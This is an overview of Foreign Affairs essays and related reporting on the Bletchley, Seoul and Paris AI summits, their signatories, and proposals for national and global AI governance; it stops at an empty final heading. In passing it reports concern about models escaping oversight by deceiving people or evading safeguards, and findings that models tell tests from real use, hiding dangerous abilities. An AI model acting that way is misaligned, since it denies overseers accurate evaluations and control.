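# Foreign Affairs commentary on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

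## What the three summits agreed and who signed

*Foreign Affairs* is an American magazine on international relations, published since 1922 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Officials, former officials and scholars write most of it, largely for people in the same fields. Since its founding, its policy has been to print conflicting opinions without endorsing them, so an essay there is its author's view and not the magazine's.

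Several Foreign Affairs contributors have written about three summits on artificial intelligence (AI): at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. Each summit produced texts that governments were free to join, but none produced a treaty. The lists of signatories changed considerably over those fifteen months.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

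The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with executives of the leading Western AI companies. On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. In its announcement, the UK government (2023) highlighted the presence of both the United States and China.

The invitation to China had caused a row in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asking him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

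The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with three paragraphs on the benefits of AI and on familiar worries such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, then turns to its main subject, frontier AI. The governments used this term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could also cause harm. They warned that people may misuse a powerful model on purpose, or that a model may fail to do what humans intend and slip out of their control. They considered these risks hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The signatories, including the United States and China, were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation, and they accepted that the most capable models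 could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The governments made modest commitments in response. The declaration is non-binding. Its verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own policies in response, which might differ by country. They also undertook to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No country took on a duty to license models, inspect laboratories or stop a release. The declaration sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, creates no enforcement body and does not address military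 AI.

The second day's main text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China or any Chinese company. It is a statement on the need for governments and AI developers to work together on testing. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, so the smaller group without China already existed at Bletchley, one day after the larger group agreed its declaration.

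The most lasting result may have been a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. After the summit, the British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first, to test advanced models and study their risks. The United States announced a similar institute in the same week. Governments had previously depended almost entirely on what companies chose to tell them about their models. The institutes gave them staff who could run tests, though they still needed the companies' consent to access unreleased models. The summit also led to a scientific assessment under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report.

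### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The title no longer included the word "safety", and in the leaders' text safety became one of three linked goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

On the first day of the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and, as an annex, a Statement of Intent on safety science. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders backed the creation of more AI safety institutes and said they aimed to link them in a network, which might share information about models, record incidents and build tests together. South Korea pledged to found its own institute, and the network planned to meet in San Francisco later that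 year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

On the second day, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted a longer statement, which is more specific about frontier risks than anything from Bletchley. It describes two kinds of capability that could make a model severely dangerous. One is meaningful help to non-state actors in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is an ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They had not yet agreed where the thresholds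 would lie or what would happen if a company crossed one.

At Seoul, China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministerial statement. South Korean officials had said beforehand that it would attend the ministers' session, so its absence from the list does not mean it stayed away. Compared with the Bletchley list, the ministers' list omits Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The United States signed all the government texts at Seoul.

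The companies made their promises in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen firms agreed to them at the summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government noted in its press release that one of the sixteen, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined just before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

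The document archive AGORA reproduces the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In outline, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It decides in advance how much severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it set that threshold, and gives concrete examples. It also explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing the files that contain its trained parameters. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit.

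On paper, the pledge not to build a model goes further than anything a government accepted at the three summits. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" (including its home government "as appropriate"), and judges for itself whether it has reached them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and may revise its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

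Compliance has been partial. Ten months after the deadline, twenty companies had signed up, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American AI evaluator METR, listed twelve with published policies. The eight missing from the list include all three Chinese signatories, as well as IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 does not explain why "safety" disappeared from the name, because leaders in Seoul had already written of the "AI Action Summit to be held in France" in May 2024. The French hosts had aims of their own, including investment in French AI, for which they announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according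 to *France’s AI Action Summit* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English. The signatories listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy
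- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- environmental sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for a network of observatories to track AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed plans for a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel under the United Nations, but accepted no limits on what they or their companies may build.

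The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. It does not contain the word "frontier" or mention biological weapons, loss of human control, the safety institutes, or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to prepare in time for Paris. A footnote in the French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), limits the text to civilian uses of AI and describes this limit as consistent with the earlier summits.

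That version, dated 11 February 2025, has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The list includes China and India, and the Canadian copy matches it. Other counts differ, partly because the French presidency issued more than one list. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also dated 11 February, lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and names 15 organisations after the countries, including UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. CSIS gave a total of 61. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée said more countries might join in the hours after the event, so late signatures may explain some of the difference.

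Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are not on the list of 60: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last two got nearly all the attention.

JD Vance, the American vice president, addressed the summit on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which he recalled as the name of the earlier meeting. He made four points. He said the United States would keep its AI technology the world's gold standard and be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that the administration would pursue AI in a way that favoured workers. Vance criticised the European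 Union's rules on online content and data protection, and suggested that large companies that ask for safety regulation may be protecting their own position. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, arguing that it would take reliable power plants and chip factories. He also warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, citing subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He did not name China but almost certainly meant it.

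The United States gave no official reason for declining to sign, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, mentioned widespread speculation that the wording on diversity and inclusivity had put the administration off. That is plausible, but the Seoul Declaration, which the United States signed under President Biden, had already called for "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and for environmentally sustainable technology. If such language was the obstacle, the US position had changed more than the wording had.

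Explaining why Britain did not sign, a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the government agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied following the American lead, and a spokesman said "This isn't about the US" in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Five months later, Baroness Twycross repeated these reasons in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

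The complaint about security has a basis, since the Paris statement barely mentions the subject. The complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain sponsored, offered no more mechanisms for governing AI than the Paris statement did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

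Later in February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both continued to test advanced models.

The positions of the two largest AI powers, text by text, were these:

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Agreed | Agreed |
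| Bletchley, November 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Named | Not named |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company commitments | Most of the leading firms signed | Zhipu.ai signed; two more firms joined in 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Paris statement | Did not sign | Signed |

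India, the co-chair in Paris, hosted the next meeting in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

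## Global institutions or national law first: three essays from around Bletchley

In August 2023, eleven weeks before governments met at Bletchley, *Foreign Affairs* published a plan by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman for governing AI through new global institutions. Bremmer founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and by then ran another AI company, Inflection AI. In the magazine that December, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford University, argued instead that national governments should regulate first. In January 2024 the magazine published an essay by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, on what regulation should aim at.

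How much Bletchley achieved depends on which side of this dispute is right. If rules for AI fail unless they cover everyone, a text that both the United States and China accepted is a real beginning. But if only national parliaments and regulators can make enforceable rules, a summit can do little until they have acted.

### Why Bremmer and Suleyman wanted global institutions

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, began by contrasting the speed of AI development with the slowness of regulation. By their figures, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. The European Union had needed ten years or more to regulate online platforms, and its AI Act would not apply in full until 2026. They also thought AI was unusually hard to contain. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked online within days of its release, and within three years of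 GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth its size. Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but a finished model runs on far fewer chips, so the controls do little to stop it from spreading.

Politics made matters worse. A handful of companies controlled what the models could do and who could use them, and only they understood most of what they were building. Washington and Beijing each feared falling behind the other more than they feared the technology, so neither would slow down. The paradox in the title is that AI's rapid development both creates the problem for governments and makes it steadily harder for them to solve.

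Much of the case for putting global institutions first rests on a comparison with climate change. Any country that cuts its emissions helps a little, whatever the others do. Bremmer and Suleyman thought AI safety works the other way, because one dangerous model released from the worst-governed country could harm everyone, however good the law is elsewhere. This argument is convincing for a model that anyone can download and use to make a weapon, but much less so for discriminatory decisions or lost jobs, which a government can act on at home even if its neighbours don't.

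They offered five principles for a new system:

- It should be precautionary, preventing harm before it happens and leaving developers to show that a system is reasonably safe.
- It should be agile, changing as the technology does.
- It should be inclusive, with companies, scientists, trade unions and others taking part alongside governments.
- It should be impermeable, covering every country and the whole supply chain from chips to users, with entry easy and exit costly.
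- It should be targeted, with voluntary guidance for some risks and strict enforcement for others.

The third principle was the most unusual. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted technology companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, because they thought rules made without the people who control the technology would fail. Companies that helped write the rules would also be bound by them, and governments would have less need to rein them in later. But companies could write rules to suit themselves, and Suleyman ran one of the companies that would have gained a seat. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture and reserved a final veto for states, but proposed no other safeguard. The summits partly followed this principle, above all with the Seoul commitments, but those were voluntary. Bremmer and Suleyman had already written that an earlier set of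 company pledges, which Inflection AI had joined, were "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation".

On these principles they proposed at least three overlapping regimes, each with a precedent. A global scientific body would establish the facts about AI for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China by applying monitoring and verification methods from arms control to advanced chips and data centres, perhaps with a third party doing the policing. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to crises and could take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so.

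The proposed board is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, a group of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators that watches for threats to the global financial system. The Financial Stability Board cannot legally compel its members to act, so Bremmer and Suleyman were asking for something much stronger, and they did not explain why states would agree to it. They admitted that political will was lacking and that few powerful groups wanted AI contained. Their board would also depend on national law to give authorities the power to remove an AI model.

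### The case for starting at home

In *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* (December 2023), Schaake argued that regulation must start with national governments. She opened with four recent initiatives, all from a period of about six weeks, and gave Bletchley no special place among them. The G-7 countries had issued a non-binding code of conduct for AI developers in late October, and the Bletchley pledge followed in early November. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to begin talks on military AI, and European lawmakers had reached a political deal on the AI Act.

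Of the four, only the AI Act was going to be enforceable in court; the others were a voluntary code, a declaration and a promise to talk. Schaake wrote that scholars and politicians had all recognised an urgent need for government regulation, to keep AI within the law and to protect national security, human rights and economic competition. Regulators, courts and competition authorities do these jobs within countries, and the Bletchley Declaration created no international body to do them.

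Schaake was also more optimistic than Bremmer and Suleyman about governments' ability to regulate AI. Bremmer and Suleyman thought its complexity and speed would make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules in reasonable time. Schaake had argued that spring in *Can We Govern AI?* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology podcast, that the United States and other governments could still rein in the companies despite the technology's complexity.

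Other writers reached part of Schaake's conclusion by different routes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected much of the regulation to be domestic and treaties on many AI questions to be impossible in the short and medium term. This was partly because the European Union wanted to protect rights, China wanted above all to control information, and the United States mostly relied on voluntary commitments. The paper still supported international work, because borders cannot easily contain access to AI models. It proposed many overlapping institutions with different memberships and called Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley prudent. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also called attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature, but praised the many separate efforts already under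 way.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Nelson, 2024) shifts attention from who should regulate AI to what regulation is for. In the subtitle, Nelson urged policymakers to focus on AI's "possibilities, not its perils". Her record suggests this was not a plea for lighter rules. In the Biden White House she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which informed the president's executive order on AI, according to *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025). In a later essay, *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, she described governance as an essential part of AI innovation. In *Three Fallacies*, her published remarks from the Élysée Palace during the Paris summit, she similarly said that thoughtful governance could make AI strengthen human rights and democracy. For Nelson, rules help a society gain AI's benefits, and a government can pursue that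 aim without waiting for a global agreement on catastrophic risk.

### What became of the scientific panel

The scientific body came closer to being built than anything else Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, so it is a fair test of the international route. It was also the easiest part, since members of a panel that reports on evidence don't have to give anything up. Even so, the legal scholar Aziz Huq, writing in Foreign Affairs (2024), counted the pair among the optimists and doubted such plans. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves acknowledged in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (December 2023) that the climate comparison has a limit, because climate policy has a single overriding objective, lower emissions, and AI policy does not.

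Two bodies now do this work. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser. The twenty-nine include China but not the United States, though many individual Americans took part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but no Chinese company appears among the reviewers. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers, as did Nelson and Schaake.

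Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. For the AI report, national nominees give technical feedback and the writers decide what goes in. The report makes no policy recommendations and need not represent the view of any government that supported it. This process made the writers faster and more independent, but it also meant that no government has had to endorse their findings.

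Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that testing models before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

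The second body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is closer in form to what Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established it in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They sit as individuals and do not represent their countries. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

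The 2026 safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks from the most advanced models, partly to complement the UN panel. The panel's preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. In it, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Governments discussed AI at a UN meeting in Geneva that month, with the panel's work as an input. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, four years after Bremmer and Suleyman asked for an agile system.

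Neither body binds anyone. UN News (2026) described the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the safety report has no more authority. Yet the United States opposed the panel when the General Assembly voted on it in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

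This record supports each side in part. Governments could share scientific advice without first matching their national laws, so international cooperation was not premature, at least for fact-finding. But Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted the panel's findings to inform negotiations, and two stronger regimes alongside it. No international body can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and the United States, home to most leading AI companies, has voted against even the least burdensome part of the plan.

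### How far national law has come

Schaake's preferred route has produced more law, most of all in Europe. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. As the Carnegie Endowment explained, the Act puts stricter duties on riskier systems, bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and backs its rules with fines. Enforcing it has been difficult. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that member states were struggling to coordinate regulators with different structures and too little capacity. A worldwide system would be harder to coordinate than these 27 countries, which share one statute.

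Few other governments have followed the EU either. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, argues that the Act imposes costs on companies before they can launch anything, so governments elsewhere borrow its language about trustworthy AI but choose lighter rules for particular sectors. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, but they largely target political content, and by early 2024 officials had relaxed some of them to avoid holding back industry.

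In the United States, Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn’t Real* recounts that Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in January 2025 and told officials to change policies that might hinder AI development. In December 2025 he announced an order to stop the states from making their own AI rules. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, called this one of the most interventionist American approaches to technology in a generation, because it used federal power to take authority from the states.

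The reversal weakens the case for putting national law first. Schaake's statement that everyone had recognised the need for government regulation fairly described the politics of late 2023, but fourteen months later Vance was arguing against such regulation in Paris. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the administration also threatened to leave international AI agreements and pressed allies to loosen their own rules. A country that legislates alone may therefore face pressure from its largest ally or trading partner to loosen its rules.

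Both routes are now limited because most of the leading companies are American. A global regime without the United States would leave those companies out, and national law in Europe has limited reach over the models they build at home. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, sees no incentive for Washington to constrain its own industry, and suggests that lasting international governance may come only after a crisis has made inaction clearly worse than cooperation.

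## Why the safety agenda faded: Elbaum and Mallaby's "The AI Trilemma"

*The AI Trilemma*, by Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, a year after the Paris summit. It asks why calls for countries to govern AI together had become rare. Elbaum is a computer scientist. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has written a biography of Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg. The essay names all three summits, but the decline it describes fits Washington better than the rest of the world, since 117 countries voted for the UN's scientific panel that same month.

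### Four causes and their timing

Elbaum and Mallaby gave four reasons why the safety agenda faded. The Trump administration disliked regulation. AI had become so important to American economic growth that slowing its development looked costly. Chinese models such as DeepSeek's were competing with American ones. And advocates of safety had put too much on their agenda.

Of the reasons the safety agenda faded, Trump's role is the easiest to place in time. Mallaby told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that the leading AI companies had worked with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. Ben Buchanan, who handled AI policy at the National Security Council, had found them more inclined to ask for regulation than to resist it. Trump then took office wanting faster development, and regulation dropped off the agenda. But in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's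 Mythos model proved so good at hacking that the Trump administration, in Mallaby's words, did "a 180" on regulation.

Economic growth was a further reason for the administration to leave AI alone. In a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby estimated that spending on data centres accounted for at least half of American economic growth. A rule that delays new models could put some of that spending at risk. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026 after Democrats won control of Congress, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI down, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

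The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Its success strengthened the old argument that America shouldn't slow down if China won't. Other *Foreign Affairs* essays of the period show how common this framing had become. Elbaum himself had written *What If China Wins the AI Race?* with Adam Segal in June 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), published that autumn, has a subtitle about what America needs to "win the innovation race". A subtitle is thin evidence, but this one is notable because Buchanan is the official who had talked to the companies about safety two years earlier.

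All three causes help explain American policy in 2025, but they come too late to explain the Paris agenda. In July 2024, when Biden was still president and few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, Pouget (2024) reported in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority. The Seoul summit had dropped "safety" from its title two months earlier. Trump's election probably mattered by reducing the pressure on the French hosts to put frontier risks back on the agenda. Pouget described strong American support for the British agenda at Bletchley, but that support was gone by February 2025.

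### Was the safety agenda too broad?

The summit texts give little support to the fourth cause, the breadth of the agenda. The Bletchley Declaration concentrates on frontier AI, and the ministers in Seoul were even more specific. The broadest text came last, in Paris, and included only one short paragraph on safety. If breadth had weakened the safety agenda, the broad text should have come before the decline. Instead, governments widened the agenda as they lost interest in frontier risks.

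Elbaum and Mallaby could reply that the problem was the wider campaign for AI safety, not the communiqués. People worried about biased algorithms, lost jobs, disinformation and human extinction all appealed to safety, and an opponent could attack whichever concern was least popular. Vance did something like this in his Paris speech, where he criticised both European rules on online content and hand-wringing about safety. This is a plausible account of American politics.

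It does not fit France, where the official complaint was closer to the opposite, namely that the Bletchley agenda was too narrow. According to Pouget, an AI commission appointed by the French government argued that existential risks should not drive policy. It wanted more attention to the concentration of power over AI, the disruption of work, and the erasure of languages and cultures.

### The French case for openness

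The commission's report is a good guide to French thinking because the commission's leader was also organising the Paris summit. According to Pouget's summary, the report argued that warnings about powerful models were largely hype, and that governments and companies could use them to justify barriers to entry. Those barriers would leave AI development with the firms that already dominated it, most of them American.

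The commission had in mind a rule in Biden's executive order that required American providers of computing power to tell their government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. Washington presented the rule as a safety measure, but the French commission saw it as an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget pointed out that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own companies.

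France's alternative was openness. If anyone could download, study and adapt a model, a few American companies would find it harder to keep challengers out. President Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, as part of a long effort to give Europe a position independent of Washington and Beijing. France also had an industry to protect. The French start-up Mistral had made open models a large part of its strategy, and France had nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail while trying to weaken its rules on powerful systems.

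Pouget thought the message could appeal well beyond France, since many countries worried most about missing out on AI. He was less impressed by how France handled the risks. It had signed declarations about grave dangers while playing those dangers down, and the AI Act would oblige it to regulate misuse and loss of control anyway. He also thought France had to show that it wanted more than protection for its own companies.

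One detail from Mallaby's research gives the French suspicion some support. He told Goldsmith that Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had suggested to Sunak in 2023 that Britain hold an international discussion on AI safety and invite China. Mallaby heard this from Sunak's advisers; Hassabis had never mentioned it. So the head of a dominant laboratory helped to inspire the summit that put frontier risks on the international agenda. But the risks can be real even if regulating them would suit Google, and Hassabis had worried about them since founding DeepMind in 2010, when it had no market position to defend.

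Safety advocates mainly object that openness cannot be undone. Mallaby cited a large cyberattack in Mexico by attackers who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because customers reach those models through the companies' servers, the companies could cut the attackers off. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Mallaby's conclusion that no one can favour both regulation and open weights goes too far, because a regulator could test each open-weight model before release and stop only the dangerous ones. He and Elbaum propose roughly this for all advanced models.

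### The trilemma

Elbaum and Mallaby claim that a country cannot maximise national, economic and societal security from AI at the same time. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Mallaby put this in terms of what American policymakers want: to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public. There are three ways to fall short, depending on which goal gives way:

- A government that puts national strength and growth first lets companies build and release models quickly. The public has to live with the accidents and the disruption to jobs. American policy in 2025 was close to this.
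- A government that puts national strength and public safety first keeps the most powerful models under tight control. Businesses then get them late or not at all, and growth suffers.
- A government that puts growth and public safety first can spread useful AI through the economy while holding back at the frontier. A rival may then get the strongest military and hacking tools before it does.

Put this way, the claim is hard to dispute, because no one can maximise three goals that compete for the same money and time. It is harder to say how much of one goal a government must give up to gain some of another, but Mallaby's other views suggest it may be fairly little. He thinks the race with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on who puts AI to work across the economy. If so, a few weeks of testing before a release would do little harm to national strength. Testing might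 even increase it, since companies may be quicker to adopt a model that somebody has checked.

Mallaby also thinks governments can ease AI's damage to society at a reasonable cost. He compares AI with the surge of Chinese imports after 2001, which by his figures eliminated about two million American jobs over twelve years. The loss was small relative to the American labour market, but it turned many voters against trade. Since AI could have a similar political effect even if few people lose their jobs, he wants governments to act early. His suggestions include insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, a shift of taxes from labour to capital, and accounts that give young Americans shares in AI companies.

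### A tax on risk and a veto on releases

To make the choice less painful, Elbaum and Mallaby proposed a "risk tax" that companies could reduce by doing safety research. In their example, a 5% tax on a $1 billion model comes to $50 million. A company that spends $200 million on safety research gets a 25% credit, also worth $50 million, so it owes nothing.

The numbers balance for the tax office but not for the company. If it spends S million dollars on safety research, up to 200, it pays S for the research and 50 − 0.25S in tax. Its total cost is therefore 50 + 0.75S, which rises with every dollar of research:

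| Safety research | Credit | Tax owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 million | $25 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | $0 | $200 million |

A company that cared only about its costs would do no safety research and pay the $50 million tax, because avoiding it would mean spending $200 million. The credit does make safety research 25% cheaper, which could be enough to justify work that has some commercial value, such as making a model more reliable or a lawsuit less likely. But a company that already planned to spend $200 million would avoid the tax without doing any additional research.

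With a 100% credit, the company would lose $50 million whether it paid the tax or did the research, so it might as well do the research, but it would have no reason to spend more than that. With either credit, officials would have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have good reason to relabel ordinary engineering to qualify. The tax in the example also depends on what a model costs, not how dangerous it is.

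Their other proposal, a government power to veto the release of a model, does not have this weakness, because a company cannot pay its way out. In June, Mallaby compared it to how American regulators treat aircraft and medicines. A federal authority would run compulsory tests on frontier models before release, trying to get them to help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. If it succeeded, the company could not release the model. Mallaby expected this to be practical because companies train such models on huge clusters of chips that are easy to find.

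The American government has moved only part of the way. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

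Officials have also used informal pressure. According to Mallaby, the administration let Anthropic release Mythos more widely, then reversed itself and told the company to withdraw it, while leaving a comparable OpenAI model alone. He called this chaotic and arbitrary. The episode is also a fair argument for a veto written into law, with published criteria and a right of appeal, because a government that fears a model will try to stop it anyway.

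### The prediction of no sudden explosion

Elbaum and Mallaby thought a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely. In this scenario, a model becomes good enough to build its successor, which builds a better one, and progress soon becomes too fast for anyone else to catch up. Mallaby calls belief in this the "singularity delusion". In the podcast he gave two reasons for doubting it. Companies and armies adopt new tools slowly, because they have to settle who is liable for mistakes, whether customers agree to the use of their data, and how much supervision a model needs. Using AI across an economy also requires data centres and electricity supply, which take time to build.

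Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, where a company can use its own model for research without waiting for customers to adopt it. Mallaby's argument about shortages of chips and power is stronger, because these also limit AI research, which depends on large experiments.

Events since February have made the prediction look less reliable. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told the hearing on 30 September that the laboratories could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. This is one expert's forecast, and progress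 has so far been fast but not explosive. But AI can already do much of the work of improving AI, which is the first step in the argument.

### Hugging Face and the return of regulation

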